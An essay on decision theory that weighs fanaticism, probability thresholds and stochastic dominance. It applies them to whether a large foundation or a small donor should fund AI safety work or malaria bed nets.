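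If a donor considers only the effects of his own gift, dominance doesn't rank saving one person for certain against a long shot at saving a million, because the first is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save many. But the total value of the universe also depends on many things that the donor can't affect and knows little about, such as how many other planets have inhabitants. Tarsney showed that this uncertainty can make the long shot more likely than the certain rescue to reach any given level of total value.

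Suppose the gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people. Suppose also that the value of everything else, measured in lives, has an even chance of being within 10,000 of some central figure and a fair chance of being much further away. (This is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails.) Saving one person helps the total reach a given level only if everything else falls short of that level by at most one life, whereas the gamble, if it succeeds, makes up for any shortfall of up to a million lives.

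| Level of total value | Added chance of reaching it by saving one person | Added chance from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| A million below the central figure | 1 in 314 million | 1 in 628,000 |
| The central figure | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A million above the central figure | 1 in 314 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other level, so even a cautious donor should take it. But if its chance of success were one in a billion, it could raise the chance of reaching any level by at most one in a billion, however many people it might save. Saving one person would then raise the chance of reaching the central figure by more, so the gamble would no longer dominate, and the donor could turn it down.

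How small a chance the donor may refuse depends on how uncertain he is about everything else. For a curve of this shape and a large enough payoff, the gamble is better if the curve's width is at least the sure benefit divided by the gamble's probability. In this example, that is 1,000 lives. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the universe is wide enough for odds of one in a billion, and probably for much longer ones. This result requires fat tails, because with an ordinary bell curve, saving one person would do better at very low levels of total value.

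Wilkinson used the same result to argue for fanaticism. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism would save the one person rather than take the gamble if he knew the value of everything else, but is extremely unsure how much good and bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Because of dominance, he must take the gamble. Yet he knows that if he settled the question through years of archaeology, he would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever he found. Wilkinson thinks this is far more absurd than fanaticism.

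The argument is less decisive than it looks, because fanatics have a similar problem. The player with two St Petersburg tickets also knows that, whatever the first one wins, he will want to swap it for the second once he sees the result. Kosonen argues that the principle Wilkinson relies on, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. She concludes that people must give up some principle of rationality they find compelling.

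### A foundation and a small donor

These disagreements affect a large foundation and a small donor differently. If the foundation's $100 million in AI safety grants lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, as assumed earlier, and every dollar helps equally, a $5,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 200 million. In expectation, the foundation then saves 800,000 people, compared with 20,000 if it bought bed nets, and the small donor saves 40 people, compared with one.

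| View | Foundation's choice | Small donor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected lives saved | AI safety | AI safety |
| Ignore chances below one in a million | AI safety | Nets |
| Value has a limit, so saving everyone is worth less than 200 million times as much as saving one person | Nets | Nets |
| Follow stochastic dominance, with uncertainty about everything else of at least 200 million lives | AI safety | AI safety |

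Only the threshold gives the foundation and the small donor different answers. The other views treat them alike because the sure benefit and the chance of success shrink by the same factor when the donation is smaller. Under the threshold, 20,000 small donors acting separately would buy nets, but they would fund AI safety if they first pooled their money in a $100 million fund.

Monton's argument from a single lifetime gives a foundation little support when the chances are tiny, even though the foundation makes many grants. If it runs fifty programmes of $100 million, each with its own 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, there is still a 99.5% chance that none of them does. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people think about their choices as a long series, all but the most risk-averse would want to choose the highest expected value every time.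 This is a strong reason for a foundation to accept a 10% chance of success on each grant, but a much weaker reason to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Kosonen thinks a donor may have to consider what everyone's efforts could achieve together. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. If people refuse to launch a defence because it will probably fail, they launch none, although launching them all would almost certainly save the planet. She gives what she calls a conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which is enough to pass Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's.

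A reader of the *Summary* asked why a donor should care about this collective probability when he controls only his own gift. The question is fair, since his $5,000 doesn't cause anyone else to give. Kosonen's example works better as an argument against probability thresholds than as a reason to count other people's chances as one's own. A donor who multiplies his own small chance of making the difference by the lives at stake can justify his gift without counting anyone else's.

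### Small or unsupported?

People who call an argument Pascalian may mean that its estimate of the probability is very small, or that nobody has good evidence for that estimate. Both complaints often apply to the same proposal, but they need different answers.

Each ticket in a lottery with 200 million tickets has a tiny chance of winning, but anyone can calculate that chance. The risk from large asteroids is also tiny but well supported. A 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe is much larger, but that estimate rests on the judgement of experts who disagree by a factor of more than 100.

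The two complaints are easy to confuse because small probabilities are often hard to support. To confirm a chance of 1 in 200 million by counting, you would need hundreds of millions of similar cases. Without them, you need a reliable account of how the event happens, like the ones we have for lotteries and asteroid impacts.

Philosophers who debate fanaticism mostly avoid this problem by stating the probabilities in advance. For example, the devil's first ticket fails exactly 0.1% of the time. Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism therefore gives no reason to trust a number that a charity has made up. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions may also mix up the two complaints. When we imagine a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, we naturally wonder whether the evidence is reliable or somebody is tricking us. They think fanatical choices might seem reasonable if we could set those doubts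 aside.

Karnofsky objected mainly to poorly supported odds, and was willing to take long shots when the evidence for the odds was good. The fanatic's answer to the trilemma doesn't address this objection, and better evidence wouldn't satisfy someone who refuses all long shots on principle.

The lack of evidence is the more serious objection to an AI safety donation, because it matters whichever view of small probabilities a donor holds. The figure of 1 in 200 million depends on an unsupported assumption about what $100 million can do. If the true chance is 1 in 200 billion, the $5,000 donation saves 0.04 people in expectation, and none of the four views in the table favours it over nets.
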